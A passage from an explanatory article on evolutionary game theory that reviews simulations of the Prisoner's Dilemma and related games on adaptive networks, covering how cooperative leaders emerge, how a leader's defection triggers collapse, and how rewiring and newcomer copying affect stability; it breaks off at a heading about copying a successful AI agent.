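The process can also fail if a searching defector links to the leader and earns more than the leader does. The leader then copies the defector, and the agents that follow the leader defect too. In the 2001 simulations, this risk was greatest when b was high and p was around 0.05, because the leader gained partners slowly while defectors could earn a lot. At p close to 1, the leader was generally the richest agent throughout.

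Some evidence suggests that cooperators also attract more followers in other versions of the game. Zhihai Rong and colleagues recorded which neighbour each agent imitated most often and found that cooperators were more likely to become leaders, according to a summary from AIP Publishing. This correlation doesn't establish that cooperating made them leaders. In the model with changing partners, though, the rules give cooperators an advantage in keeping followers.

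### When the network stops changing

Most large simulations eventually reached a stationary state, in which no agent changes its strategy or partners. *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks* (Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2004) gives two conditions that such a state must meet when p is above zero and some agents cooperate.

The first is that no two defectors play with each other. If two did, the poorer one would have a richer partner. It would then either copy a cooperator and change its strategy, or copy a defector and sooner or later stop playing with that defector. The only exception is an exact tie in payoffs, which is unlikely.

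So every remaining defector plays only with cooperators. It must earn more than all of them, or it would copy one of them and start cooperating. Its victims, in turn, must not copy it, so each victim needs a cooperating partner that earns even more than the defector does. This gives the second condition:

Π_j > Π_d > Π_i

Here Π_i is the payoff of the exploited cooperator, Π_d the payoff of the defector, and Π_j the payoff of the cooperator that the exploited one copies. In the last row of the six-agent table, D and E each earn 1, B, which exploits them, earns 2.6, and C, which they copy, earns 4. If every defector and each cooperator it exploits meet both conditions, no agent has a reason to change anything.

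This means the richest agent in the network must be a cooperator, because every defector has victims with a partner richer than the defector. This cooperator can't have any defecting partners, since they would have to earn more than it does. All its partners cooperate, so its payoff equals its number of partners.

The model also depends heavily on agents comparing accumulated payoffs. If they compared average payoffs instead, a defector whose partners all cooperate would earn b per partner, which is greater than 1, while a cooperator could earn at most 1. No victim could then have a partner that earns more than the defector, so either everyone would cooperate or everyone would defect.

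A population of defectors never fully settles, because the agents keep dropping each other and searching for cooperators that no longer exist. But their strategies don't change, so cooperation can't return.

### Leaders, conformists and exploiters

In a stationary state, Eguíluz and colleagues distinguish three roles:

- A **leader** is a cooperator that earns more than all its partners. The "absolute leader" earns the most in the whole network.
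- A **conformist** is a cooperator with a richer cooperating partner, which it copies. Most agents are conformists.
- An **exploiter** is a defector that earns more than all its partners but that none of them copy.

In the six-agent example, C ends up as the leader, B as an exploiter and the others as conformists. No agent starts with a role. F starts as the only defector and becomes a conformist, while B starts as a cooperator and becomes the only exploiter. Eguíluz and colleagues got the same three roles when all agents started with the same number of partners, so the roles can emerge without any agent having an initial advantage in connections.

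The imitation network shows influence by drawing an arrow from each agent to the one it copies. In a stationary state, the arrows between cooperators form trees. Each conformist copies a cooperator with a higher payoff, which may in turn copy one with a still higher payoff, and the path ends at a leader. Exploiters have no arrows because they copy nobody and nobody copies them.

In one simulation of 10,000 agents at b = 1.75 and p = 0.1, the absolute leader's tree contained about half the population. Most of these agents had no direct link to the leader. If a leader has 57 partners and seven others copy each agent below the leader, the second layer contains 399 agents and the third 2,793. At that rate, a tree of 5,000 needs at least four layers.

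The tree shows where a change could spread, but not how much an agent needs the leader while nothing is changing. If the leader started to defect, its partners could copy it in one round, their followers in the next, and so on. Until then, most conformists don't play with any defector, so they would keep cooperating in the next round even without a partner that earns more than they do. Those that play with a defector need a cooperating partner that earns more than the defector, but this may be a moderately well-connected conformist instead of the leader.

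### A higher temptation produces a larger leader

The 2001 simulations compared fixed and adapting networks at different levels of temptation. The table shows the share of cooperators after 300 rounds, with an average of eight partners and p = 1.

| b | Cooperators, fixed network | Cooperators, adapting network | Leader's partners | Most partners of any defector | That defector's payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
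| 1.15 | 90% | 98.9% | 25.8 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| 1.35 | 58% | 98.8% | 40.5 | 11.7 | 15.8 |
| 1.55 | 38% | 98.8% | 54.1 | 11.8 | 18.3 |
| 1.75 | 3% | 98.3% | 56.9 | 13.0 | 22.8 |
| 1.95 | 1% | 96.2% | 72.1 | 14.0 | 27.4 |

As b rises, cooperation nearly disappears on the fixed network but hardly changes on the adapting one, where the leader's number of partners almost triples. Letting the network adapt has a similar but somewhat weaker effect on cooperation when agents have only four partners on average. At b = 1.75, 9% of these agents cooperate on the fixed network and 88.5% on the adapting one.

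At b = 1.15, the leader has 26 partners, not many more than the roughly 21 that the best-connected agent in a random network of this size would have by chance. At higher b, the leader has far more partners than chance would produce.

Part of the reason is that a high temptation makes it harder for ordinary cooperators to protect each other. Suppose a cooperator in a random network has eight partners, one of which is a defector that also has eight partners, and everyone else cooperates. At b = 1.15, the defector earns 9.2, and the chance that at least one of the cooperator's other seven partners earns more is about 97%. At b = 1.75, the defector earns 14, and the chance drops to about 22%, because few agents have 15 or more partners.

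Without unusually well-connected cooperators, most victims at b = 1.75 would therefore copy the defector. The network needs at least one cooperator that earns more than the richest defector. The table's last column shows roughly how many partners this takes, from about 13 at b = 1.15 to 28 at b = 1.95. In this sense, cooperation relies more on its leaders as the temptation to defect grows. Eguíluz and colleagues likewise found that at high b there are fewer leaders and they earn larger payoffs.

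The leader has more partners than it needs to out-earn the best-connected defector. At every b in the table, its payoff is two to three times as high. The extra partners probably come from the early rounds. When b is high, more agents defect at first, so more of them search for new partners, and a cooperator that keeps a high payoff through this phase gains more followers. This would also explain why the best-connected defector has so few partners at every b, since defectors lose links during the same searches.

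The adapting networks are still less uneven than the scale-free networks of Santos and Pacheco. In the 2004 simulations at high b, the number of agents with a given degree falls roughly exponentially as degree increases, faster than a power law. In a Barabási–Albert network with 10,000 agents and eight partners on average, the largest hub typically has several hundred partners. A leader with 57 partners is small by comparison, but it only has to earn more than defectors with up to 13 partners.

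Cooperation here can persist without the compact clusters it depends on in the lattice. Two partners of the same agent were at most 6% more likely to be linked to each other than on a random network. When agents drew 1% of their new partners from their existing partners' partners, triangles of linked agents became about a hundred times more common, but most other results stayed the same. Cooperators can therefore be spread across the network as long as those next to a defector also have a richer cooperating partner.

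### Defectors earn more than most cooperators

Few defectors remain on the adapting network, but they earn more on average than cooperators do. Both typically have about eight partners. In the stationary state, all of a defector's partners cooperate, so at b = 1.75 a typical defector earns about 14. A typical cooperator gets 1 from each partner that cooperates, so it earns just under 8.

Eguíluz and colleagues found the opposite on the fixed network, where cooperators earned more on average. A defector there can be stuck with other defectors and earn nothing from them. When it can replace them, it either finds cooperators to exploit or becomes a cooperator itself.

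Agents copy individuals, and the highest-earning individuals are cooperators. At b = 1.75, the leader earns about 57 and the best-connected defector about 23. If agents instead copied the strategy with the higher average earnings in the whole population, defection would take over.

The leader earns 57 because it has 57 cooperating partners. A conformist with eight partners earns at most 8 by copying the leader, and would earn more in the next round by defecting. Copying keeps conformists cooperating only because they look at the leader's total payoff and don't check whether its strategy would work as well for them.

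The resulting population is very unequal. Eguíluz and colleagues measured the inequality of payoffs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and approaches 1 when one agent earns everything. They found that the coefficient could be twice as high as on a random network.

### When no leader survives

The high levels of cooperation apply to simulations that reached a cooperative stationary state. The 2004 averages leave out those that ended with everyone defecting. At b = 1.6 and p = 0.01, everyone ended up defecting in 6% of the simulations with 10,000 agents and 80% of those with 1,000. Even if the other 20% of the simulations with 1,000 agents reached full cooperation, average cooperation across all simulations of that size would be only 20%.

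A larger population probably does better because it is more likely to contain at least one cooperator that keeps a high payoff while most of the others defect. The fleet in the code-base example has only a few hundred agents, so its size would make it more likely to lose cooperation altogether than to develop a stable leader. That risk may be much lower when agents change partners quickly. Zimmermann and colleagues report that total defection was rare in the 2001 simulations when p was high enough and the initial share of cooperators was large.

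In all the main results, 60% of agents start as cooperators. In 2004, Zimmermann and colleagues found that starting with fewer made total defection more likely, although the general dynamics stayed the same. The model therefore explains how an already cooperative population can organise itself around leaders, but not how cooperation could start among defectors.

The simulations also cover a narrow set of payoffs. *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008) notes this limitation and applies a related model to a much wider range. In the original model, a cooperator always earns zero from a defector. If it took a loss instead, leaders would probably be threatened, as cooperating hubs are on fixed networks. The threat would probably be greatest for a cooperator that has only just begun to pull ahead while thousands of defectors are still searching.

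## What happens when a leader starts to defect

A network that has settled around a few leaders stays the same until something disturbs it from outside. In 2001, Zimmermann and colleagues simulated such a disturbance in a network with a high temptation to defect (b = 1.75) and slow rewiring (p = 0.05). The network had settled by about round 180, and they forced the leader to defect in round 200. Cooperation collapsed, then swung up and down before returning to a high level.

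Eguíluz and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2005 with b = 1.7 and partners changing as fast as strategies (p = 1). They switched the leader to defection in round 500, and cooperation again collapsed, oscillated and recovered. In the 2001 simulations, switching the strategy of an agent that wasn't a leader usually caused only a short disturbance.

Both papers show a single run with a forced switch, and the comparison with ordinary agents has no figures. The experiments therefore show that one agent can bring down cooperation among 10,000, but not how often this happens or how often cooperation fails to return.

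### The first rounds after the switch

Suppose the leader has 57 partners, all of them cooperators, and b = 1.75. It earns 57 as a cooperator and about 100 in the round after it switches. Nobody else in the network earns that much, so every partner copies it. One round later all 57 partners defect, and the leader earns nothing from them. But each of the 57 now exploits its own partners who still cooperate, and those partners have a reason to copy it.

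The table shows the payoffs in a simplified network, with defectors' payoffs in bold. Every agent except the leader has eight partners, the followers share no partners except the leader, and no agent drops a link.

| Round | Leader | Each of its 57 followers | Each of the followers' 399 other partners | Defectors in the network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the switch | 57 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | **99.75** | 7 | 8 | 1 |
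| 2 | **0** | **12.25** | 7 | 58 |
| 3 | **0** | **0** | **12.25** | 457 |

In round 4 there are 3,250 defectors, and by round 5 defection could reach everyone. Switching the leader back to cooperation in round 2 would help little, because its followers would then exploit it and spread defection to their own partners.

Defection spreads less easily on a real network, because an agent next to a defecting follower keeps cooperating if it has a cooperating partner that earns more than the follower's 12.25. On a random network with eight partners per agent, about 56% of agents in this position would have one. But a follower with 20 partners earns 33.25 when it defects, and almost no agent has a cooperating partner that earns more than that. Defection therefore probably spreads mainly through the leader's better-connected followers.

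The speed of rewiring determines what happens to the leader. At p = 1, under the 2005 rule, all 57 followers drop the leader in the same round they copy it, so it loses its position at once and another cooperator has to replace it. At p = 0.05, each follower has at most a 5% chance of dropping it each round, and the leader still has about half of its old partners after 13 rounds. It could become a leader again if it returned to cooperation in time.

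An ordinary agent with eight cooperating partners earns 14 when it defects. If it plays with the leader, which still earns 56, it copies the leader and cooperates again one round later. Some of its other partners may copy its defection before then, but the leader won't. The leader would copy a defecting partner only if that partner earned more than 56, which requires at least 33 cooperating partners. An agent with that many could start a crisis by defecting, even though it isn't the absolute leader.

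### Crises without an outside shock

Cooperation can also collapse without outside interference while the network is still settling. As the previous section described, this can happen when a searching defector links to the leader and out-earns it. Zimmermann and colleagues (2004) point out that a crisis can also start among ordinary cooperators, when a defector becomes richer than the cooperator its victims have been copying.

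A defector overtakes a leader with K cooperating partners once it has more than K/b victims, where b is the temptation to defect. If a new leader has 20 cooperating partners, a defector needs 18 victims to overtake it at b = 1.15, and only about one agent in 600 on the initial random network has that many partners. At b = 1.95, 11 victims are enough, and 18% of agents have at least 11 partners. A leader is therefore much less safe in its early rounds when the temptation is high.

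Slow rewiring makes this vulnerable phase last longer, because searching defectors replace partners a twentieth as often at p = 0.05 as at p = 1. Copying does not slow down, so a single round next to a richer defector is still enough to convert the leader.

The published runs fit this account, but they don't isolate the effect of rewiring speed, p. In the 2001 simulations, with the temptation to defect set at b = 1.75, crises occurred at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.05, and the run at p = 0.01 ended with everyone defecting. At p = 0.005, the leader grew slowly and cooperation rose on average, but that run also had a lower temptation, b = 1.35.

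Fast rewiring doesn't rule out crises either. Eguíluz and colleagues kept the network fixed for the first 200 rounds, so cooperation was already low when agents could begin to change partners. Although p was 1, cooperation then went through several large swings between rounds 220 and 300 before it settled. Each crisis started a few rounds before cooperation peaked, when a defector linked to a cooperator with a lower payoff. When most agents cooperate, a defector looking for new partners easily finds cooperators to exploit, and defection can spread to many others.

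### Recovery and the all-defector trap

After a collapse, most links connect two defectors, who earn nothing from each other, so a cooperator needs very few cooperating partners to be the richest agent in its neighbourhood. At b = 1.75, a defector linked to one cooperator earns 1.75. A cooperator with two cooperating partners earns 2, so the defector copies it. A cooperator with only one earns 1 and copies the defector.

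Recovery starts from the few cooperators that still have high payoffs. Defectors looking for new partners link to them, just as they did to the first leaders. In the 2001 simulations, cooperation reached its lowest point at about the time the leader regained the highest payoff in the network.

Many recoveries fail, which produces the oscillations. A defector that finds several cooperators before it finds a high-earning one can overtake the new leader and start another collapse. Zimmermann and colleagues call this a Sisyphus effect. The network is stable only if each exploited cooperator has a partner that earns more than its exploiter, so a large share of cooperators isn't enough.

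If no cooperator survives, universal defection is permanent. The failure rates in the previous section (6% with 10,000 agents and 80% with 1,000, at b = 1.6 and p = 0.01) come from runs without a forced switch, so they measure the risk while a network is forming, not the risk when an established leader defects.

The two rates are roughly what one would expect if cooperation only had to survive in one part of the network. If a population of 1,000 fails 80% of the time, ten independent populations of that size would all fail about 11% of the time. That is not far from the 6% for a population of 10,000, although the parts of one network aren't independent.

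### When agents change strategy at random

If agents occasionally switch strategy at random, every leader will sooner or later defect. Zimmermann and colleagues found that when these switches were rare enough, leaders still sustained cooperation for nearly all values of b between 1 and 2. More frequent switches made universal defection more likely, and above a certain b, which depended on the switching rate, universal defection always occurred.

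To keep cooperation high, the network has to recover before its next leader defects. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching strategy per round, so a leader lasts 1,000 rounds on average. If recovery takes as long as the network took to settle at the start, it takes about 10 rounds at p = 1 and 1,000 at p = 0.01. The faster network would then spend most of its time at high cooperation, while the slower one would have barely recovered when it lost its leader again.

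Some hubs matter more than others, though. In *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, Holme, Trusina and colleagues ran the game on e-mail and online contact networks of tens of thousands of people. The links were fixed, agents copied their highest-scoring neighbour, and in typical runs each agent had a 0.1% chance per round of switching strategy at random. Cooperation jumped between several fairly stable levels, with brief spikes in between.

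To find the cause, Holme and colleagues switched one agent's strategy at a time and let the network settle. A single switch could move the whole network to another level of cooperation. At the four moments they examined, the ten most influential agents all had at least 111 partners, but on average only 5.5 of them were also among the ten best-connected agents. The effect of a switch can also depend heavily on timing. In a much smaller network, a karate club with 34 members, switching the best-connected member from defection to cooperation would have had almost no effect in one round but would have made everyone cooperate in the next.

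The links between hubs also mattered. In the large networks, the ten best-connected agents had fewer links to each other than expected by chance. When Holme and colleagues connected all the largest hubs of a Barabási–Albert network to each other, the intermediate levels disappeared and the spikes became larger and wider. Holme and colleagues suggest that when one hub switches, the others soon follow, and cooperation takes longer to recover.

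### Copying by chance and updating in turn

All the crises described so far depend on everyone copying their richest neighbour. Eguíluz and colleagues mention probabilistic copying as an alternative for later work. Applying the payoff-gap rule to the leader with 57 partners gives an idea of how probabilistic copying could change the outcome.

In the first round after the switch, a follower with eight partners has a one in eight chance of comparing itself with the leader. If it does, it has a 93% chance of copying the leader. About 7 of the 57 followers therefore defect in the first round, instead of all 57. If nothing else influences them, it takes about eight rounds for half to defect. In the meantime, some may copy other cooperators, so cooperation declines gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

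The leader also takes longer to return to cooperation. In the fixed-network simulation by Szolnoki and colleagues, the defecting hub took around 16,000 steps to switch.

Chance in copying doesn't make hubs safe from random strategy changes. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2018), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, studied fixed networks of about 1,000 agents with accumulated payoffs. An agent compares itself with one random partner and copies it with probability

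1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the partner's payoff minus its own. At equal payoffs the probability is 50%, and a larger β makes agents respond more strongly to differences. The table shows the share of cooperators after a million updates, starting from 80%.

| Network | No random changes | 1% chance of a random change per update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Barabási–Albert | 97% | 47.5% |
| Random, equal degrees | 58% | 41% |
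| Lattice | 55% | 28% |

Cooperation falls most in the scale-free network. Ichinose and colleagues explain that cooperation there has almost no chance to recover once a cooperating hub has defected. Random changes alone would pull any population towards 50% cooperation, so a level of 47.5% suggests that the hubs no longer do much to sustain it. But the sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable, because the scale-free network had a higher temptation (1.25 instead of 1.005) and a much smaller β.

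Synchronous updating may also exaggerate the severity of the crises, since all the leader's followers see its high payoff at the same moment. Eguíluz and colleagues report that letting agents update at different times changed no important result. However, the 2004 paper mentions this check only for the average level of cooperation, so it is unclear whether the crises were just as severe when agents updated at different times.

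*Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence*, by Kim, Trusina and colleagues, provides some evidence. They put 1,024 agents on a lattice and let about 20% of them also watch one influential agent, which could see only its eight neighbours. Agents copied whichever neighbour had the highest average payoff. At b = 1.3, about 76% normally cooperated, but the influential agent caused cooperation to break down suddenly at times.

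A breakdown began when the influential agent defected while seven of its eight neighbours cooperated. This gave it an average payoff of 7 × 1.3 / 8, or about 1.14, while a cooperator can average at most 1. With only six cooperating neighbours it would have averaged 0.975, and a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated could still have earned more. Cooperation recovered more slowly than it collapsed, but still quickly: the shortfall shrank by almost two thirds every 4.4 rounds.

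Kim and colleagues still saw breakdowns when agents updated in random order, but the breakdowns were rarer and less dramatic. The paper gives no figures for this version. In their model, an agent without a high accumulated payoff can also bring down cooperation, as long as many others watch it.

### When exploited cooperators can leave

The original model doesn't let cooperators leave the defectors that exploit them. Eguíluz and colleagues expected that letting cooperators leave would raise cooperation and conjectured that it could also limit large crises, but they tested neither effect.

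After a leader is forced to defect, much would depend on whether its followers copy it or change partners first. In the original model, agents copy first. A follower sees the leader earn 100 and defects in that same round, before it has a chance to leave. If followers could leave before copying, those that left would escape the leader's influence, but those that stayed would still copy it.

Leaving should work better against a defector that gains victims gradually. Suppose it gains one victim per round, and each victim has a 5% chance of leaving per round. The number of victims then levels off at 20, when departures match arrivals. At b = 1.75 the defector earns 20 × 1.75 = 35, too little to overtake a leader with 57 partners. So the conjecture is more plausible for spontaneous crises than for forced ones.

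Later work mainly tested whether leaving raises cooperation. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators. Each agent started with 30 partners in the main simulations. They used a harsh form of the dilemma in which a cooperator loses 1 to a defector and the defector earns 2. An agent that plays with a defector may try to redirect the link to one of the defector's other partners. If the defector wants to keep the link, each agent's chance of getting its way depends on the two payoffs, using the same formula as the copying rule above.

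Santos and colleagues set β to only 0.005, so payoffs had little influence. For example, a cooperator with 15 cooperating and 15 defecting partners earns 0 and a defector in the same position earns 30, but the cooperator still manages to leave 46% of the time.

The outcome depends on W, the number of attempts to rewire a link for each attempt to copy a strategy. With 30 partners per agent, cooperators died out when W was small and eliminated the defectors once W exceeded about 4. This threshold was higher when agents had more partners, because there were more links to rewire.

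The largest hubs appeared near the critical value, where the few surviving cooperators attracted links from everyone else. With faster rewiring, more cooperators survived and shared these links, so the hubs were smaller. A population that changes partners quickly may therefore depend less on any single cooperator.

The small β also weakens the hubs' influence. Suppose a hub with 57 cooperating partners starts to defect and earns 114, while a follower whose 29 other partners cooperate earns 28. The follower has a 1 in 30 chance of comparing itself with the hub, and then copies it with 61% probability, compared with 50% if their payoffs were equal. A sudden collapse like the one in 2001 is unlikely under this rule, whether or not agents can leave. Santos and colleagues did not force any hub to defect, so their results don't show whether leaving would protect a population that copies its richest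 members.

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, calculated what happens when links change much faster than strategies. Links form and break at fixed rates that depend on the strategies of the two agents. Let φ_CC be the share of possible links between cooperators that exist at any time, and φ_CD the corresponding share between cooperators and defectors. The advantage of cooperators in finding each other is

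r = (φ_CC − φ_CD) / φ_CC

In their game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each link and its partner receives a benefit B. If r is greater than c/B, cooperators do better than defectors once their share of the population exceeds

(1 − r)c / [r(B − c)]

In their example, the benefit is twice the cost, 62% of cooperator pairs are linked, and 17% of cooperator-defector pairs are linked. This makes r about 0.73 and the threshold about 37%, close to the 35% they report for 100 agents.

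Fast rewiring thus turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which each strategy does better than the other when it is common enough. The ability to leave protects cooperation against small disturbances, but a large enough one can end cooperation permanently. With cooperation at 90%, a disturbance that turned a third of the population into defectors would leave 60% cooperating, and cooperation would probably recover. One that left only 30% cooperating would probably lead to universal defection.

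This held even when rewiring was no faster than copying. In simulations by Pacheco and colleagues, the results departed clearly from the calculations only when rewiring was about 10 to 100 times slower than copying. When it was slower still, cooperators had no chance, as in a population whose links never change.

Both models give everyone the same readiness to change partners. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) let this readiness evolve too, and found an arms race between cooperators and defectors to adjust their ties faster.

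Fast rewiring can also cause crises. In *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks and its failure*, Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross (2009) simulated 100,000 agents with an average of 20 partners. When rewiring was fast and strongly favoured the more successful strategy, long periods of almost full cooperation ended in sudden episodes of widespread defection. These collapses could happen without a leader because agents judged a strategy by the average payoff of everyone using it, so no individual's success had special influence.

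The agents played a snowdrift game, in which cooperating with a defector earns more than defecting against one. With the study's payoffs, an agent with 20 cooperating partners earns 12 if it cooperates and 20 if it defects. So when almost everyone cooperates and a few agents switch to defection, defection has the higher average payoff. This helps it spread and helps defectors keep their links when partners change.

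In this model, the ability to change partners protects cooperators only while cooperation is the more successful strategy. Zschaler and colleagues found that collapses came further apart in larger populations, and that the swings were smaller when agents judged strategies only by the payoffs in their own neighbourhood. The model differs too much from the Prisoner's Dilemma with leaders to refute the conjecture about leaving, but it is a counterexample to the general idea that fast partner choice prevents crises.

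## Collapse when new agents copy successful ones and their connections

*Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which agents never change strategy or look for new partners. The population changes only because newcomers arrive and old agents disappear. Newcomers copy successful agents, including many of their connections. This is enough to make cooperation collapse and recover repeatedly, even if no leader defects.

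### The rules

The agents play the donation game with accumulated payoffs: a cooperator pays c for each partner, and the partner receives b. Most of the simulations described here have 100 agents and a b three times as large as c. Each step has four parts:

1. A newcomer picks a role model from the whole population. An agent's chance of being the role model is proportional to (1 + δ)^payoff, with δ = 0.01.
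2. The newcomer copies the role model's strategy. With a probability of 1 in 10,000, it adopts the opposite strategy instead.
3. It links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's partners with probability q.
4. A random agent disappears, along with all its links.

An agent's success affects how likely newcomers are to copy it, but not how long it survives. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.85, a newcomer whose role model has 20 partners starts with 17.6 partners on average, so it immediately shares most of the role model's connections.

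### Dense cooperation and invasion

Suppose c = 1 and b = 3. A cooperator with 30 cooperating partners earns 60, and one with 20 earns 40. Newcomers are about 22% more likely to copy the first (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22), and they inherit most of its links. The agent that disappears has an average number of links, so a population of cooperators becomes more densely connected.

Density also makes defection more profitable. A defector with k partners earns kc more than a cooperator would in the same position, because it avoids the cost c on every link. With c = 1, newcomers are 1.01^k times as likely to copy it. The advantage is 4% for a defector with 4 partners and 49% for one with 40.

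The defector's copies link to many of the same cooperators and further reduce those cooperators' payoffs. Cavaliere and colleagues found that defectors spread rapidly from the start of an invasion. As cooperators become rare, the defectors' payoffs fall too, but by then newcomers mostly copy defectors simply because there are so many of them.

### Why the network breaks up late

The network stays well connected while defectors invade and falls apart only after they have taken over. While some cooperators remain, the most successful defectors are those that exploit many of them. Newcomers copy these defectors' links as well as their strategy, which keeps the network dense.

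Once the last cooperator is gone, everyone earns zero and newcomers pick role models at random, so having many partners no longer makes an agent more likely to be copied. If agents have 20 partners on average, a newcomer still adds about 17.6 links, but the agent that disappears removes about 20, so the network loses about 2.4 of its 1,000 links per step.

The average number of partners then falls towards p/(1 − q), which is 4 here. The remaining gap halves about every 230 steps. At q = 0.95, each halving would take about 690 steps, because newcomers copy more of the links. This fits the simulations, in which the delay was longer at higher p and q.

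A newcomer can link only to its role model and the role model's partners, so it never connects two separate groups. Once parts of the network have separated, they can't rejoin.

### Rebuilding from a pair

Recovery starts when a newcomer happens to cooperate among defectors. At first it has the lowest payoff in the network, or shares the lowest if it has no partners. With two defecting partners it earns −2, while each of them earns 3. If another newcomer copies it anyway and links to it, each cooperator earns 2 from the other. They do best if they have no defecting partners, and in the simulations the growing clusters of cooperators were separate from the defectors.

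The advantage is small at first. In a group of ten cooperators who all play with each other and nobody else, each earns 18. Newcomers are 20% more likely to pick one of them than a defector that earns nothing. As the group grows, its members gain partners and become more attractive role models, so cooperation and connectivity rise together. The group replaces the old fragments, which die out rather than being repaired.

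Many attempts to recover cooperation fail. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) used the same model without random strategy changes and introduced a single cooperator into a network of defectors. This was repeated 20,000 times for each value of q, and no value guaranteed a recovery. Cooperation recovered in the 2011 simulations because they ran for 100 million steps, and random changes kept producing new cooperators.

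### Prosperity and stability

Cavaliere and colleagues measured prosperity as the population's total payoff relative to that of a network in which everyone cooperates and plays with everyone else. At b/c = 3 and p = 0.6, they found a trade-off between prosperity and stability as q varied.

At q = 0.6, switches between full cooperation and full defection were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75. The cooperators formed several separate groups, and a defector's copies could link only to agents in its own group. But this more stable network had low connectivity and low prosperity. A cooperator with two partners, for example, earns 4, compared with 198 in a fully connected network of 100 cooperators.

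Prosperity was highest at a larger q, close to the value where switches were most frequent. The population then spent long periods in dense cooperation, with frequent but short collapses. At even higher q, the network behaved like a well-mixed population and defectors dominated.

The frequent switches at q = 0.3 probably have a different cause, which is largely luck. The average agent there has only about one partner, so payoffs are small and have little influence on which strategy takes over. In *Instability in Evolutionary Games*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2012) showed that luck alone can cause such switches, using a model without payoffs or links. Newcomers copied random agents and occasionally adopted the opposite strategy, and the population still swung between nearly all cooperators and nearly all defectors.

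They then made newcomers favour richer role models but link to a fixed number of random agents. In this version, which used the snowdrift game, cooperators dominated except for brief interruptions, and the number of links hardly mattered. Swings in cooperation are therefore weak evidence that dense networks are fragile. Better evidence is that the rate of switching changes a hundredfold with q in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, where newcomers copy connections.

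The 2016 experiments tested the effect of q by introducing one defector into a network of cooperators. Cooperation nearly always survived over a wide range of q but failed abruptly above a threshold. The threshold was lower when payoffs had more influence on the choice of role model. As q approached the threshold, unsuccessful defectors became more numerous and took longer to disappear. These warning signs are hard to use because an observer has to know who is defecting.

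### When payoffs barely matter

Cavaliere and colleagues also derived a formula for weak selection, where δ is close to zero and payoffs have very little influence on whom newcomers copy. Let G be the probability that two linked agents have the same strategy, and G₀ the corresponding probability for two agents picked without regard to whether they are linked (with a small correction because the network changes). Cooperators make up more than half the population on average if

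b/c > (1 − G₀) / (G − G₀)

If linked agents always shared a strategy, any b greater than c would do. If links said nothing about strategy, no benefit would be large enough. For a large population with rare random strategy changes, the condition becomes

b/c > (3 + 3v + v²) / (2v + v²), where v = N(1 − q)

N is the number of agents, so v is small when newcomers copy nearly all of their role model's links. The probability p drops out because it scales the number of links between all kinds of agents by the same factor. The table compares the formula with the simulations for 100 agents.

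| q | v | Minimum b/c under weak selection | Simulations at b/c = 3, p = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 1.01 | Very few links, frequent switches |
| 0.6 | 40 | 1.03 | Separate groups of cooperators, switches about 100 times rarer |
| 0.75 | 25 | 1.04 | Dense cooperation, frequent switches |
| 0.85 | 15 | 1.07 | Dense cooperation with short collapses |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.33 | Close to q = 1, well connected but poor, with mostly defectors |

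Assuming a large population introduces little error, since the exact formula for 100 agents gives a minimum benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.07 at q = 0.85 and 2.39 at q = 0.99. The more serious limitation is that the condition covers only the long-run average. At q = 0.75, a ratio of 3 is far above the minimum of 1.04, yet cooperation often collapses.

The formula also doesn't capture the trade-off. Under weak selection, cooperators and defectors have the same number of links on average, so prosperity keeps rising as q increases. Prosperity peaks at an intermediate q only when payoffs matter enough for cooperators to build dense networks and for defectors to destroy them.

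### Choosing which connections to copy

In the models described so far, newcomers copy links without checking whether the agents they link to cooperate. In *Information Cascades and the Collapse of Cooperation* (Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues, 2020), newcomers received an unreliable signal of whether each potential partner cooperates. When payoffs had little influence on the choice of role model, cooperation did best if newcomers linked freely, even at the risk of including defectors. Caution worked best when payoffs strongly influenced that choice, even though newcomers then missed some cooperators.

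Cooperation suffered when newcomers also treated popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. When a few agents mistakenly connected to a defector, it looked more trustworthy to later newcomers, who then connected to it too.

Miles, Cavaliere and Yang (2024), in *Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings*, compared several ways of judging potential partners. In each of 1,000 networks per setting, they turned one random agent into a defector after 10,000 steps. When agents preferred well-connected partners, payoffs were high before the disturbance, but far fewer networks recovered after it. Favouring partners that lie on few of the shortest paths between other agents gave moderate payoffs and reduced resilience only slightly.

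A population may lose the safe linking habits it starts with. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) models newcomers that inherit their role model's linking probabilities with small random changes. They can also link to agents the role model isn't connected to. When most agents cooperate, a link to almost anyone is beneficial, so agents that make more random links do better. These links mix cooperators with defectors, and cooperation collapses.

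A cost for each link prevented this when a cooperator divided a fixed total benefit among its partners, but not when benefits and costs grew with the number of partners, as they do in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues. However, the danger came from links to strangers, and Akçay found little pressure to raise or lower the probability of copying a role model's links, which corresponds to q.

A balance between too many and too few connections also matters in group games. In *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents with higher payoffs could join more groups. Cooperation lasted only when participation responded moderately to payoffs, and some settings produced repeated cycles of growth and collapse.

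### Copying a successful AI agent

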